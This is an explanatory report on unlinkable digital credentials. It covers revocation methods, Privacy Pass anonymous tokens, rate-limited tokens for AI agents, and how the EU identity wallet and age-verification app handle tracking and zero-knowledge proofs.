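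In one common design, the issuer puts a web address in the credential, and the verifier visits it at each presentation to check whether the credential is still valid. Hoepman (2024), in *Privacy Friendly Digital Identity Wallets*, objects that this breaks unlinkability towards the issuer, which receives a query about a known credential every time the holder uses it. Sites could instead download the whole list of revoked credentials, but to look up a credential they need its number or its position on the list, and either one works as a serial number.

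Short-lived credentials avoid the check. If a credential lasts a day, the issuer can refuse to renew it. Pomcor's *Pros and Cons of Idemix for NSTIC* lists the drawbacks: constant renewal burdens the issuer, an outage leaves people without valid credentials, and a phone that has been off for a month may have to renew many at once. If the wallet renews a credential just before using it, the issuer and the site can also link the two events by their timing.

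An accumulator protects privacy better. It is a single number that represents a set, and each member has a second number, called a witness, that proves membership. Suppose the issuer assigns the primes 3, 5 and 7 to three valid credentials and publishes 2 to the power 3 × 5 × 7, or 2¹⁰⁵. The holder of the prime 5 keeps 2²¹ as a witness, because raising it to the fifth power gives 2¹⁰⁵. To revoke the credential with the prime 7, the issuer publishes 2¹⁵. The holder of 5 updates the witness to 2³, and the holder of 7 has no witness that works. A real system keeps only remainders after division by a very large number, which prevents outsiders from calculating witnesses. The wallet proves in zero knowledge that it has a matching prime and witness, so the site sees neither.

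| Method | Main cost | When a revocation takes effect | What it can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online check with the issuer | A query at every presentation | At once | The issuer learns where and when the holder used the credential |
| Published status list | Sites download a list that may reach megabytes | At the next download | The credential's position links its presentations |
| Short-lived credentials | Constant renewal | When the credential expires | Timing can link renewal and use |
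| Accumulator | Wallets update their witnesses | When sites adopt the new number | Nothing from the proof; asking for a personal update shows that the wallet is active |
| Zero-knowledge proof against a status list | A more complex proof | When sites adopt the new list | Nothing about the credential's position |

Researchers have also adapted private revocation to modest hardware. *Scalable Revocation Scheme for Anonymous Credentials Based on N-times Unlinkable Proofs* describes a design that works on existing smart cards without an internet connection. The time to check a proof grows with the logarithm of the number of revoked users. But Babel and Sedlmeir found in 2023 that large pilots still lacked private revocation with a big enough anonymity set. If a system divides its holders into small revocation groups, a site that learns someone's group has far fewer people to consider when trying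 to identify them. The lack of private revocation at scale matters to governments because the EU's highest level of assurance for digital identity calls for timely revocation.

Moro's scores suggest that revocation alone would not decide the matter. On a five-step scale for practical revocation, he rates BBS and proofs on top of ordinary signatures only one step below ordinary credentials, because they could use accumulators, proofs against a list, or short lifetimes.

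### Stopping people from lending a credential

Revocation helps after someone notices a problem. Designers have three main ways to discourage people from copying or lending credentials in the first place, but none prevents it completely.

Lehmann calls device binding essential for keeping credentials non-transferable. It stops a holder from sending the key to a friend, but the holder can still let the friend use the credential. Software on the holder's phone can receive the site's challenge from the friend's computer, pass it to the chip that holds the key and send back the proof. The site receives a valid proof from genuine hardware. A market in rented credentials could work this way without anyone breaking a chip.

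All-or-nothing sharing relies on self-interest. The scheme that Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published in 2001 could tie all of a person's credentials to one secret, so that anyone who gave away the secret for an age check would also give away, say, their bank access. This may deter a well-off professional from lending a credential to a stranger, but it does little to stop someone with no other valuable credentials, and it makes theft of the secret far worse. It also fails against the forwarded challenge, because the holder never gives the secret away.

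Biometric binding requires a fingerprint or face scan before the credential works. If the phone checks the scan, a thief can't use the credential, but a willing lender can scan their own finger for someone else or register a friend's. If the site checks it, the site can see who is in front of the camera, but it also gets an image of the person's face, which it can use to link their visits. Repeating the scan at random moments would make lending less convenient, but each scan would either give the site more data or require it to trust the phone.

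All three defences are meant to establish that the person using the credential is the person who received it. A credential can prove that its holder consented to a presentation, but that doesn't rule out lending, because someone who lends a credential also consents to its use.

### Money laundering rules and disputes

Unlinkability hides only what the holder doesn't disclose, so a bank can still identify its customers as money-laundering rules require, although those rules are sometimes taken to forbid unlinkable credentials. A customer can use an unlinkable credential to show a bank their name and address, and the bank can store both for as long as the law requires. The bank still can't match the credential's signature to the customer's visits to a pharmacy. The rules therefore limit how much a person can withhold from a bank, but they don't justify a forum or a wine shop demanding a name.

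A different difficulty arises when a bank says that a customer approved a transfer and the customer denies it. A court will want evidence that the bank couldn't have made up. A zero-knowledge proof in which the verifier, here the bank, picks the challenge is useless for this, because the bank could have forged the record. If the wallet instead derives the challenge by hashing, the bank can't forge the proof, so the stored copy can convince a judge that someone with the credential and its key took part. If the wallet also includes the details of the transfer in the hash, the proof ties the credential to that transfer, much as a signature would.

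However, if a bank keeps a proof that can convince a judge, the same proof can also convince a blackmailer who steals the bank's files. Babel and Sedlmeir discuss "designated verifier" presentations, which convince only the intended recipient. A wallet might use these for a dating site and transferable proofs for a bank, but it would need a way to determine which kind each situation requires.

If the holder discloses no name, a proof can show that a check took place but cannot identify the person checked. A wine shop accused of selling to children can produce a valid "over 18" proof for every sale, but if a teenager used a brother's phone, nothing in the proof identifies either of them. Legislators must decide whether the shop, the brother or the issuer is liable, and until they do, a cautious shop has reason to prefer a record that includes a name. Yet Moro rates BBS only one step below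 ordinary credentials for auditability as well, because holders can disclose what a particular audit needs.

### Identity escrow

Some designers would hide the holder's name from everyone except the courts. In identity escrow, the wallet encrypts the holder's identity so that only a chosen third party can read it, and sends the encrypted text to the site each time the holder presents the credential. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the text contains the identity the issuer certified, since otherwise a fraudster could encrypt a false name. After a crime, the site gives the text to the third party, which decrypts it if the agreed conditions are met. Pomcor lists this among the features of Idemix, so working software has offered it since at least 2011.

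Escrow gives auditors and courts most of what they want, but it also lets whoever holds the decryption key identify the person behind every presentation that any site has stored, including old ones. A thief who copied the key could do the same without a court order. Dividing the key among five trustees and requiring three to cooperate would protect against one dishonest employee, but much less against a government that could give orders to all five.

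Escrow also removes the protection that BBS presentations have against future computers, because each escrowed presentation contains an encrypted name. If the encryption is broken in 2045, anyone who kept the presentations can read the names.

Camenisch and colleagues rejected a trusted party of this kind because they did not want anyone to be able to identify honest users. Their alternative exposes only people who exceed a numerical limit, which is much safer but covers far fewer offences. Mathematics can detect that someone has used a credential 101 times in a day, but someone has to judge whether a post was a death threat or an invoice was false before deciding whether to reveal a name.

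Escrow would defeat much of the purpose of personhood credentials. If the issuer or a body controlled by the same government held the key, a single order could undo the protection against collusion that Adler and colleagues require.

### How much of the problem remains

Limiting how often a credential can be used is the best-solved part of stopping abuse. The theory is complete, and the single-use tokens that let people skip CAPTCHAs already apply a simple version of it at scale. Device binding also works in practice against ordinary copying, as long as even the weakest approved phone is secure. Private revocation and anonymous blocklists work in theory, but developers have yet to show that they work for a large site with thousands of new bans a day. Nobody has a good way, in theory or in practice, to stop people from willingly lending their credentials. No design can let a court identify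 an arbitrary wrongdoer without also giving someone the power to identify everyone else.

How well these gaps explain the lack of adoption depends on how a site identifies its users now. A bank that replaced named accounts with anonymous ones would lose protection against abuse, and the law would not allow it anyway. A forum that lets people register with a throwaway email address has little to lose, because its bans last only until the offender creates another address and it often has no reliable name to give to a court. If the forum used personhood credentials with pseudonyms, a ban would last as long as the person kept the same key, so the forum could stop abuse better than it can today. Fear of abuse is therefore a plausible reason for caution at banks, government offices and shops that must check ages by law, but it doesn't explain well why forums and newspapers, which have the worst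 bot problems, didn't adopt unlinkable credentials.

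## The exception: anonymous tokens that replace CAPTCHAs

The deployment record looks better if it includes anonymous tokens, which are single-use credentials that show little more than that their holder passed a check. On his blog, Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green calls Privacy Pass the most widely deployed anonymous credential standard in the world, and guesses that billions of people use it every day without knowing. This doesn't contradict Slamanig's finding of no widespread deployment, because he is mainly concerned with credentials that carry facts about a person. Optimists can reply that Privacy Pass began as a way to deal with bots, which is also what Adler and colleagues want personhood credentials to do.

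Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, released its version in November 2017. It was meant to help people who browse through the anonymity network Tor. They share network addresses with spammers, so they face repeated CAPTCHAs. According to Cloudflare's *Privacy Pass v3* (2021), people installed a browser extension, solved one puzzle and received a batch of tokens, which the browser redeemed in place of later puzzles.

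### How a browser gets and spends a token

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published three documents on Privacy Pass in June 2024. RFC 9576 sets out the roles, RFC 9577 covers the exchange between browser and website, and RFC 9578 covers how tokens are issued. They add a fourth role, the attester, to the issuer, holder and verifier. The attester checks the holder before the issuer signs a token. It might set a CAPTCHA, confirm that a phone is genuine, or look up an account.

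1. The browser requests a page, and the site replies with a challenge that names an issuer it trusts. The challenge can include a random value that ties the token to this visit, and a list of sites that will accept the token.
2. If the browser has no suitable token in store, it goes to an attester and passes the check.
3. The browser picks a random serial number, combines it with a hash of the challenge, and blinds the result. The issuer signs it unseen.
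4. The browser removes the blinding and sends the finished token to the site.
5. The site checks that the token is valid, that it matches the challenge, and that nobody has spent it before.

A dishonest issuer could still track people by giving each of them a different public key, since the key that matches a token would then identify its holder. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) therefore recommends that browsers check that they all receive the same keys. The request for a token also identifies the issuer's key with a single byte, which can distinguish at most 256 keys.

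### Tokens anyone can check and tokens only the issuer can check

*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols* (Celi, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) defines two kinds of token. One uses Chaum's blind RSA signatures, which anyone with the issuer's public key can check, so a website can start accepting these tokens without asking the issuer.

The other kind uses an oblivious pseudorandom function, which lets the issuer apply a secret key to a message it can't see. It works on an elliptic curve:

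1. The browser turns the token's contents into a point T, picks a random number r, and sends rT.
2. The issuer multiplies this by its secret key k and returns krT. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that k matches its public key, so it can't mark one person by using a special k for them.
3. The browser divides by r to get kT, hashes this together with the token's contents, and attaches the result to the token.
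4. The verifier works out T from the contents, multiplies it by k and repeats the hash. The token is valid if the results match.

Step 4 requires k, and anyone who has k can also make tokens. Like Signal's group credentials, this kind of token therefore suits a company that does its own checking, or partners that trust each other with a key. But it takes much less computation. In tests for Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), a server took 2.69 milliseconds to issue a blind RSA token, and about 0.1 milliseconds per token to issue a batch of the kind that uses k.

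### Who uses them in 2026

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) reports that the company handles billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, "primarily for privacy relay services". A relay hides a person's network address by passing their traffic through other servers. Cloudflare runs infrastructure for Apple's Private Relay and Microsoft's Edge Secure Network, and checks a token each time a user visits a website through them. The token shows that the person is allowed to use the relay, but doesn't reveal who they are. Most of these tokens are therefore used to admit a service's own users rather than to spare people CAPTCHAs.

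The figure also counts tokens, not people. If the average relay user visits 100 sites a day, five billion tokens would represent 50 million users. That is still far more than any system of unlinkable personal credentials is known to have, but well short of Green's billions, which he seems to have inferred from the size of the companies involved.

Apple introduced Private Access Tokens across its devices in 2022. The device proves that it is genuine, and the browser receives a limited, renewable batch of tokens to use at websites. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, criticises the design but says the design has shown that such limits are useful to sites. Prosopo, a company that sells CAPTCHAs, says in its post *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)* that Safari is the only browser ever to have offered Private Access Tokens.

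Google's version, Private State Tokens, lets a website that trusts a visitor issue tokens for other sites to check. In October 2025, Google retired most of its Privacy Sandbox, a set of browser tools for advertising and security without cross-site tracking, but kept Private State Tokens. Its *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* gave low adoption as one reason for the retirements. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) used weekly automated visits to the 10,000 most popular websites and found no sign of growth even in the tools Google was keeping, with one exception unrelated to tokens. These visits could miss tokens that a site requests only at login or checkout, so the study may undercount them.

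| Deployment | What a token shows | Who checks it | Status in 2026 | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's relay services | The person may use the relay | Cloudflare | Live | Most of its billions of tokens a day |
| Apple's Private Access Tokens | An Apple device passed a check | Any website that asks | Live in Safari | No figure |
| Google's Private State Tokens | Another site trusted this browser | Any website that asks | Kept in Chrome | No sign of growth |
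| Kagi, a paid search engine | The person may search | Kagi | Live | No figure |

Mozilla also lists Chrome's IP Protection, a feature for hiding network addresses, among the live uses, but a status page from Google (2025) had already marked it as discontinued.

### Why these tokens spread

Privacy Pass resembles the earlier successes. The device fetches and redeems the tokens in the background, and Mozilla attributes the successful deployments partly to having few parties, who agreed in advance on who would issue tokens and who would accept them.

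The companies also have something to gain. A relay has to restrict access to avoid giving away bandwidth, but logging its users by name would undermine the privacy it sells. Tokens let it restrict access without identifying users, and they take at most a few milliseconds of computing time. For a website, a token can spare a real customer a puzzle that might drive them away. None of the companies has published the savings, so this motive is plausible but unmeasured.

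Tokens that replace CAPTCHAs have another advantage over identity credentials because they are useful before everyone has them. A browser without a token gets the usual CAPTCHA. A shop that replaced its age check with an unlinkable credential would have to turn away customers who lacked one, or pay to keep the old check running too.

Private State Tokens help show which of these conditions matters most. Users don't have to do anything, and Google controls the browser, but independent websites have to decide to issue and accept the tokens. They seem to have stalled at that step, as CardSpace did. So a powerful company and a design that required no effort from users were not enough when the verifiers were independent.

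### A device is not a person

A token shows that some device or session passed a check. A person with five phones can collect five supplies of tokens, and a bot operator can buy old phones. Tokens also are not tied to whoever obtained them, so thousands of devices can collect tokens and pass them to one machine, which Davidson and colleagues call a "hoarding attack". An issuer can limit how many tokens each device gets, but that only raises the number of devices the attacker needs.

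A token's reliability depends on the weakest check the issuer accepts. To avoid excluding people without approved devices, an issuer might accept a solved CAPTCHA instead of a device check. The site can't tell which check a visitor passed, so any token is then no better evidence of a human than a solved CAPTCHA. AI agents can now solve many CAPTCHAs, so the issuer can't keep bots from getting tokens without excluding some people too.

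A site also can't use these tokens to enforce a ban. It can reject a token it has already seen, but it can't tell a banned user's next token from anyone else's.

### Linking people by the clock

Blinding hides the contents of a token but not when someone requested it. If a site demands a token made for the current visit, the browser has to contact the issuer immediately. Suppose the site sends its challenge at 12:00:00.0 and receives the token at 12:00:00.1. The issuer and the site could then compare logs and narrow the visitor down to the people who requested a token during that tenth of a second.

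An issuer with 100,000 requests a second would have about 10,000 candidates, but an issuer with five a second would usually have only one, the visitor. Green thinks the attack would probably be hard at Cloudflare, which often acts as both issuer and site, because Cloudflare handles hundreds of thousands of transactions a second. He reports mixed results from a quick analysis.

Having many users hides a person better on a single visit than over a series of visits. Suppose the issuer has 100 million users, all equally likely to be online, and can recognise them by account or network address. A forum member logs in on each visit, so the site knows that the same person has returned. The first visit leaves 10,000 candidates. Each wrong candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of also being a candidate on the second visit, so about one wrong candidate would remain, and a third visit would almost certainly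 rule that one out.

Browsers can avoid this by fetching tokens in advance and spending them later, but attackers can also hoard tokens that stay valid. *The Privacy Pass HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Pauly, Valdez and Wood, 2024) suggests that a browser could instead wait a little before spending a fresh token. This would help only if the delay were long enough for many other people to request tokens, and visitors dislike waiting.

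A site can also learn about a visitor by checking which of several issuers' tokens they have. Checking for ten issuers can sort visitors into as many as 1,024 groups, even though each token is anonymous.

### Who decides which devices count

The most convenient check for the user is device attestation, in which the manufacturer's hardware certifies the device and its software. The user doesn't have to solve a puzzle, and an attacker can't copy a phone as cheaply as a program. But attestation also lets the manufacturer decide whose software is acceptable.

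This was the main objection to Web Environment Integrity, which Google abandoned in 2023. Under that proposal, a device would have vouched to websites for its browser, operating system and hardware. Mozilla argues that users would have lost control both to the attester, which would have chosen which systems to approve, and to each website, which would then have chosen which browsers to admit. A new browser would have needed approval from both the attester and a website before its users could visit that site.

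Apple's tokens reveal less, but Mozilla objects to them on similar grounds, because they show a site that the visitor's device follows Apple's rules. Mozilla also says their privacy depends on the organisation that vouches for the device not colluding with the separate one that issues the tokens. If that is right, the tokens fall short of the strongest form of unlinkability.

The harm depends on what happens to visitors without a token. A Linux user who has to solve a CAPTCHA instead is only inconvenienced, but one who gets a blank page is shut out. Pauly and colleagues try to keep sites usable without tokens by having browsers sometimes ignore a request for a token, and sites sometimes not ask for one. This would reveal when a site had accidentally broken access for people without tokens, but it can't stop a site that wants to exclude them. As CAPTCHAs get worse at stopping bots, sites will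 also have more reason to drop them.

The test Cloudflare proposes is whether anyone can build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. If approval from certain manufacturers becomes the only workable signal, it writes, "we should stop". The test is sensible, but Cloudflare doesn't say who would apply it.

### Tokens for AI agents

AI agents make the limits of single-use tokens more pressing. Thousands of people's agents may visit a site from the same data centre, running the same software, so a site that blocks one abusive agent may block them all. The company that runs the agents can sign their requests with its own name, as OpenAI and Google do, but signing with each customer's name would reveal who the customers are. Instead, the company could act as the attester and allow each customer, say, 100 tokens an hour.

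When the first token in a batch of 100 turns out to belong to an attacker, nobody can revoke the other 99. Engineers have proposed two replacements for such batches.

An Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC) lets its holder make up to N unlinkable presentations at each site, using limited-use serial numbers like those described earlier. The agent contacts the issuer once and can then visit many sites at the same time. A site still can't revoke the credential before the holder reaches the limit.

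An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) has a balance that sites can change but not see:

1. The agent starts with 100 credits and a serial number that the issuer hasn't seen.
2. To fetch a page, it reveals the serial number and proves that it has enough credits, without showing how many. It does this by proving that it can write its balance as a binary number of limited length; 12, for example, is 8 + 4. A negative balance can't be written that way.
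3. The site deducts one credit for a normal request, or perhaps 40 for a suspicious one, and returns a new credential with a fresh, hidden serial number.
4. If the site is sure that it is under attack, it returns nothing. The agent has then spent its old credential and has no new one.

With ACT, an agent has to wait for each response before it can make the next request, which is awkward for an agent that opens twenty pages at once. The table scales Cloudflare's measurements up to 1,000 requests, including issuance.

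| Scheme | Server time | Data sent | Can a site cut off an abuser early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA tokens | 2.7 seconds | 810 kB | No |
| Oblivious-function tokens, issued in one batch | 0.16 seconds | 160 kB | No |
| ARC | 0.74 seconds | 290 kB | No |
| ACT | 1.8 seconds | 2 MB | Yes |

The older oblivious-function token is still the cheapest option, so a site would choose ACT for the control it gives. In their current form, ARC and ACT also require the issuer and the site to share a secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only at sites behind Cloudflare. Orrù (2024) notes in *Revisiting Keyed-Verification Anonymous Credentials* that designers can often use a pairing to let anyone check credentials from schemes like these, and Cloudflare points to BBS as a possible route.

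Both schemes have backing from large companies. Schlesinger and Katz wrote the ACT draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (2025), at Google, and Cloudflare is helping to develop both schemes. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) uses ARC to limit web agents. According to the April 2026 version of that draft, a site can't keep lists of banned agents or audit what a particular agent did. There is no sign that either scheme is live. Cloudflare's public demonstration gives an agent three credits to spend on fetching a pizza menu, and in April 2026 the company still described the schemes as work in progress.

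These credentials hide a customer from websites but not from the company that operates the agent. If the agent runs in that company's data centre, the company can see every page it visits.

### An open version, and its critics

In June 2026, Cloudflare announced a more ambitious plan, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. It would let any website vouch for people it already knows, such as paying subscribers or long-standing account holders. At a second site, the visitor's browser would exchange that endorsement for a credential with a hidden balance, similar to ACT. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the endorsement came from a source on the second site's approved list, without revealing which one. An agent could use its owner's credential, or the company running the agent could vouch for it.

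Hiding the endorser protects the visitor's privacy, since an endorsement from a dating site would otherwise reveal that the visitor is a member. But a new visitor backed by a bank then gets the same starting allowance as one backed by a free email service, so sites have to set the allowance with the weakest endorser in mind. Sites also can't see directly which endorser is letting bots through. Mozilla proposes that browsers submit encrypted reports, from which several servers could jointly calculate a score for each endorser without seeing any individual's report.

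The critic at rud.is (2026) accepts the cryptography but regards PACT as a new form of Web Environment Integrity, because whoever may issue the tokens would hold the power. He warns that sites could gradually turn an optional convenience into a requirement, and that security researchers, web archives and Tor users often have nobody to vouch for them. The comparison with Web Environment Integrity is partly unfair, since PACT doesn't require approved hardware or software. But a cautious site might accept only endorsements from Apple and Google accounts, and Mozilla itself worries that sites will be conservative about which endorsers they accept. PACT is so far a sketch without finished specifications.

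Mozilla's examples of endorsers imply a lower standard than TechSpot's description of them as sites with strong knowledge of "personhood". Someone with three subscriptions could get three endorsements, which is acceptable for making a million fake visitors expensive, but not for giving each person one vote.

### How much carries over to people

Privacy Pass has shown that unlinkable proofs can run at the scale of the web without slowing anyone down, which removes one doubt about personhood credentials. If PACT succeeds, a personhood issuer could join as another endorser, and sites that already accepted tokens would need little new software. Websites would then have a much weaker reason to wait for one another. Cloudflare's *Privacy Pass* documentation already includes an example of a token that proves someone is of age.

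Enrolment is much harder to carry over to personhood credentials. Apple can check a phone automatically because the customer has already bought it. A personhood issuer has to check each person and make sure it hasn't enrolled them before, which a browser update can't do.

Sites that want one account per person would also need more than today's tokens, which can't show whether two registrations came from the same person. ARC comes closest to meeting this need. If an issuer gave each person one credential with a limit of one presentation per site, a spammer could register only once at each forum. But when that credential expired, the spammer could register again with its replacement, unless the issuer ensured that both contained the same secret key. And until someone builds a version of ARC that anyone can verify, the forum would need a copy of the issuer's key, which would also let it create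 credentials for any number of fake people.

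## Whether a legal duty is enough: the European identity wallet

Companies adopted anonymous tokens because they had a use for them. The European Union is instead trying to bring about private credentials by law. Its identity wallet doesn't depend on advertising, and the law that created it restricts tracking, but its designers still chose ordinary signatures. The wallet therefore helps distinguish between the explanations for past failures.

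### What the law says about tracking

Regulation 2024/1183 requires every EU member state to offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app that can hold an identity card, a driving licence, education records and other official documents. Nobody has to use it. The regulation applies directly in all 27 countries, so governments can't drop its privacy rules when they write national laws.

Under Article 5a(16), the wallet's technical framework must not let the issuer "or any other party" obtain data after a credential has been issued that allows a person's transactions to be "tracked, linked or correlated", unless the person explicitly agrees. The framework must also "enable privacy preserving techniques which ensure unlinkability" where a credential doesn't need to identify its user. One of the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, says that member states should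 integrate technologies such as zero-knowledge proofs. Recitals guide how courts read a law, but they don't create duties.

"Any other party" seems broad enough to cover an issuer and a website that pool their records. But the article names no algorithm or test, and it can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, the design must make linking impossible, because the rule is about what the technical framework allows, while on a looser reading it is enough to forbid issuers to keep the records needed for linking. The word "enable" is also ambiguous, since a wallet that could produce a zero-knowledge proof but normally showed a linkable credential would arguably satisfy it.

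### Where the wallet stands in December 2026

The European Commission adopted the first detailed rules on 28 November 2024, and member states have until 24 December 2026 to offer a wallet. Banks, insurers, telecoms companies, energy suppliers and large online platforms have to accept it a year later, according to GDPRLocal's *EU Digital Identity Wallet*. These two deadlines should break the deadlock in which sites and users each wait for the other to adopt first.

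Practically no country will meet the first deadline, according to Gatis Ozols, a senior official in Latvia's digital ministry (Daily Baltic, *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027*, 2026). He said the Commission was still developing certification requirements. Latvia was still working on regulations and on hiring someone to build the wallet.

| Stage | Position in early December 2026 |
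|---|---|
| Regulation and first detailed rules | In place since 2024 |
| Amended detailed rules | Published on 15 July 2026 |
| Technical framework | Version 3.0 released |
| Tests of whether a wallet works as specified | First version released; more in development |
| Certification requirements | Unfinished |
| National wallets | Most expected in 2027 |
| Duty of banks and large platforms to accept them | Starts in December 2027 |

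Forecasts for individual countries varied. Namirial, a company that sells digital identity services, rated three countries almost certain to meet the deadline, five very likely, eight likely, seven possible and four unlikely. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 would miss it. Germany was aiming for January 2027, though Biometric Update's *Germany's EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe's implementation gap* described serious doubts about whether the full wallet would be ready. A year before the deadline, the Netherlands had already signalled that it would probably be late and Bulgaria had not begun work on a state wallet, according to Biometric Update's *Will the EUDI Wallet be ready in 2026?*

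These delays would have held up a linkable wallet as much as an unlinkable one, so they are not evidence that privacy was the obstacle. But they put pressure on officials to avoid anything that might cause another delay, including new cryptography.

### Thirty copies of one card

The wallet's first design uses the batch of single-use copies described earlier, with salted hashes and ordinary signatures. Each copy also has its own device key. Lehmann calls this method "expensive & cumbersome".

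An invented example shows why. Suppose a country has 50 million wallet holders and gives each of them 30 copies of an identity credential every week:

50 million × 30 × 52 = 78 billion signatures a year

If a country of 50 million people issued each person 30 single-use credentials a week, it would need about 78 billion signatures a year, or 2,500 a second. Each phone would also have to create 30 new keys a week for each document, and adding three more documents per person would quadruple the number of signatures. Issuing each person one reusable credential every five years would take only 10 million signatures a year.

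Most of this work would be wasted, since someone who shows an identity card twice a week would throw away 28 of the 30 copies. Smaller batches would require fewer signatures, but a busy user might run out while offline and have to either reuse a copy, which lets sites link the two visits, or go without. A wallet could instead keep one copy for each site and show it on every return visit. This does little harm at a bank, where the customer logs in to a named account anyway, but it would let a news site recognise a reader who wanted to stay anonymous.

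However many copies the issuer makes, it can still trace them if a website cooperates:

1. The issuer signs 30 copies for Anna and stores a hash of each one beside her name.
2. Anna uses the seventeenth copy on a website and discloses only that she is over 18.
3. The website gives its log to the issuer, perhaps because a court or a government has ordered it to.
4. The issuer hashes the copy in the log, finds the same hash in its own records and reads off Anna's name.

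The records would fit on a single hard drive, since 78 billion hashes at 32 bytes each take up about 2.5 terabytes.

Even an order to delete the records wouldn't remove the risk completely, because the issuer chooses the salts. A dishonest issuer could encrypt Anna's citizen number and use the result as the salt for "over 18". The salt would look random to Anna's phone, the website and an auditor of the issuer's database. The issuer could decrypt it years later without having stored anything about Anna's copies. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this too, because the website never sees the salt.

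### The cryptographers' objection

In June 2024, a group of cryptographers that included Lehmann told the Commission that its design did not meet the law's requirement for unlinkability. Lehmann explains that with batches, it is "impossible" to prevent an issuer and a website from linking uses. The group recommended a scheme such as BBS instead.

The digital rights group epicenter.works also criticised the framework for having no safeguard against tracking and linking, according to *EUDI Wallet*, a 2024 article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. *Report on the Architecture of the EUDI-Wallet* (February 2025), written for vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, concluded that the specification needed "a major revision" for both security and privacy, but that the wallet could make life online much safer and more convenient.

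In its *Response to ARF Discussion topics*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) recommended considering a stricter rule, under which zero-knowledge proofs would be the default for every transaction, including those that require users to identify themselves.

The Commission responded by treating zero-knowledge proofs as an addition to the wallet. It opened a public discussion of them and, in March 2025, began drafting 11 missing technical specifications, including one for these proofs. According to the European Commission's *ARF Technical Specifications*, anyone could comment on a draft for three weeks, and a revised version would follow about seven weeks after the first. European standards bodies would take over the documents later. This drafting schedule is much faster than ISO's usual pace, but a specification for how to build proofs does not oblige any country to use them.

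The main technical document is the Architecture and Reference Framework, whose version 3.0 came out in the second half of 2026. Biometric Update's *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0* describes new requirements for looking up trusted issuers and for direct connections between two wallets, and shared tests of whether a wallet works as specified. The article doesn't mention zero-knowledge proofs. The tests cover a wallet's functions, while the certification requirements, which are still unfinished, cover data protection and cybersecurity. A wallet could therefore pass every functional test before there is an agreed way to check whether it is unlinkable.

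Biometric Update also expects future versions to bring only small updates. That would suit a proof added on top of the existing credentials much better than a move to BBS.

The German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Privacy and Security*, part of the concept for the national wallet, states that an issuer and a website should not be able to link a credential's issuance to its use, except through identifying facts that the user discloses. Yet the concept leaves out zero-knowledge proofs because the credential formats the ministry chose don't support them. The ministry treated those formats as fixed, even though they could not meet its own goal.

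Some governments have also pushed for more privacy. *Capitals at odds with Brussels over EU identity wallets*, by Maximilian Henning, reports that at a meeting in May 2026 most member states wanted to make registration certificates compulsory. These certificates let users check whether a website is asking only for the data it needs. The Commission refused to include the requirement. It also wanted to add a photograph to the basic identity data, but Spain, the Netherlands, Italy, Estonia and others opposed this. Henning writes that the Commission then gave up on putting the rules to a vote. Both disputes concern which data a website may ask for, and a country could win them and still issue linkable credentials.

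### The age app got proofs first

The Commission has also designed a smaller app that proves only that its user is above a certain age, such as 18. An approved issuer checks the person's age once, either through an existing electronic identity or by reading a passport chip and comparing the holder's face with the photograph. It then sends the person's phone a batch of signed statements. The Commission recommends a batch of 30, valid for at most three months, which is about one statement for every three days.

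The first versions relied entirely on batches of single-use statements. In 2025, the European Commission's *Commission releases enhanced second version age verification blueprint* promised zero-knowledge proofs "before the end of the year", but they came late. By April 2026, the proofs were ready to activate on Android phones, but iPhone users still had to rely on single-use statements, according to Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app*.

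The European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, revised in August 2026, calls zero-knowledge proofs the "mandatory presentation mechanism". The app must use a proof, made with the Longfellow system, whenever the phone can generate one. Websites must accept a plain signed statement from phones that can't. France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland are piloting the app as part of their national wallets.

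Whether a user gets a proof also depends on the browser. The European Commission's *Developer guide verifier* tells websites to choose among three options, in this order:

1. The website asks for a zero-knowledge proof through the Digital Credentials API, a standard way for a browser to request a credential.
2. If the wallet can't make proofs, the website asks for a plain statement through the same interface.
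3. If the browser lacks the interface, the website asks for a plain statement through an older protocol.

A person with a capable phone may still present a linkable statement because their browser is out of date. A website that wants linkable statements might also request one unnecessarily, so the fallback is safe only if the app refuses such requests.

The European Commission's *Threat Model* openly discusses the danger of collusion. It says that an issuer could trace plain statements if it secretly kept copies and a website cooperated, but that zero-knowledge proofs prevent this entirely. It calls collusion "a legal and governance problem more than a technical one" and rates the remaining risk as low, because issuers are regulated and audited and fewer people will need the fallback over time.

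This applies the looser reading of the law to the fallback, and its protection is weakest when a government compels the issuer and the website to cooperate, since regulators may not stop what another part of the state has ordered. If a fifth of phones can't make proofs, the risk also falls unevenly, because the same fifth of users, probably those with older or cheaper phones, could have every age check traced.

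### Security criticism

On 15 April 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that the age app was "technically ready" and that platforms had "no more excuses" for failing to check ages. Security researchers found vulnerabilities within hours of the app's release, according to *When Regulators Build the Age Verification App* (2026), an article by the law firm King & Spalding. Yivi's developers, who offer a rival app, have called the design broken.

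The European Commission has since described its published code as a reference implementation and "not a production-ready service". The code doesn't include a face-matching service, for example, so each country that offers passport enrolment has to buy one. The Commission analysed 24 threats and rates the remaining risk as medium for nine, low for eleven and none for four. In these ratings, it assumes that every country has completed its share of the security work.

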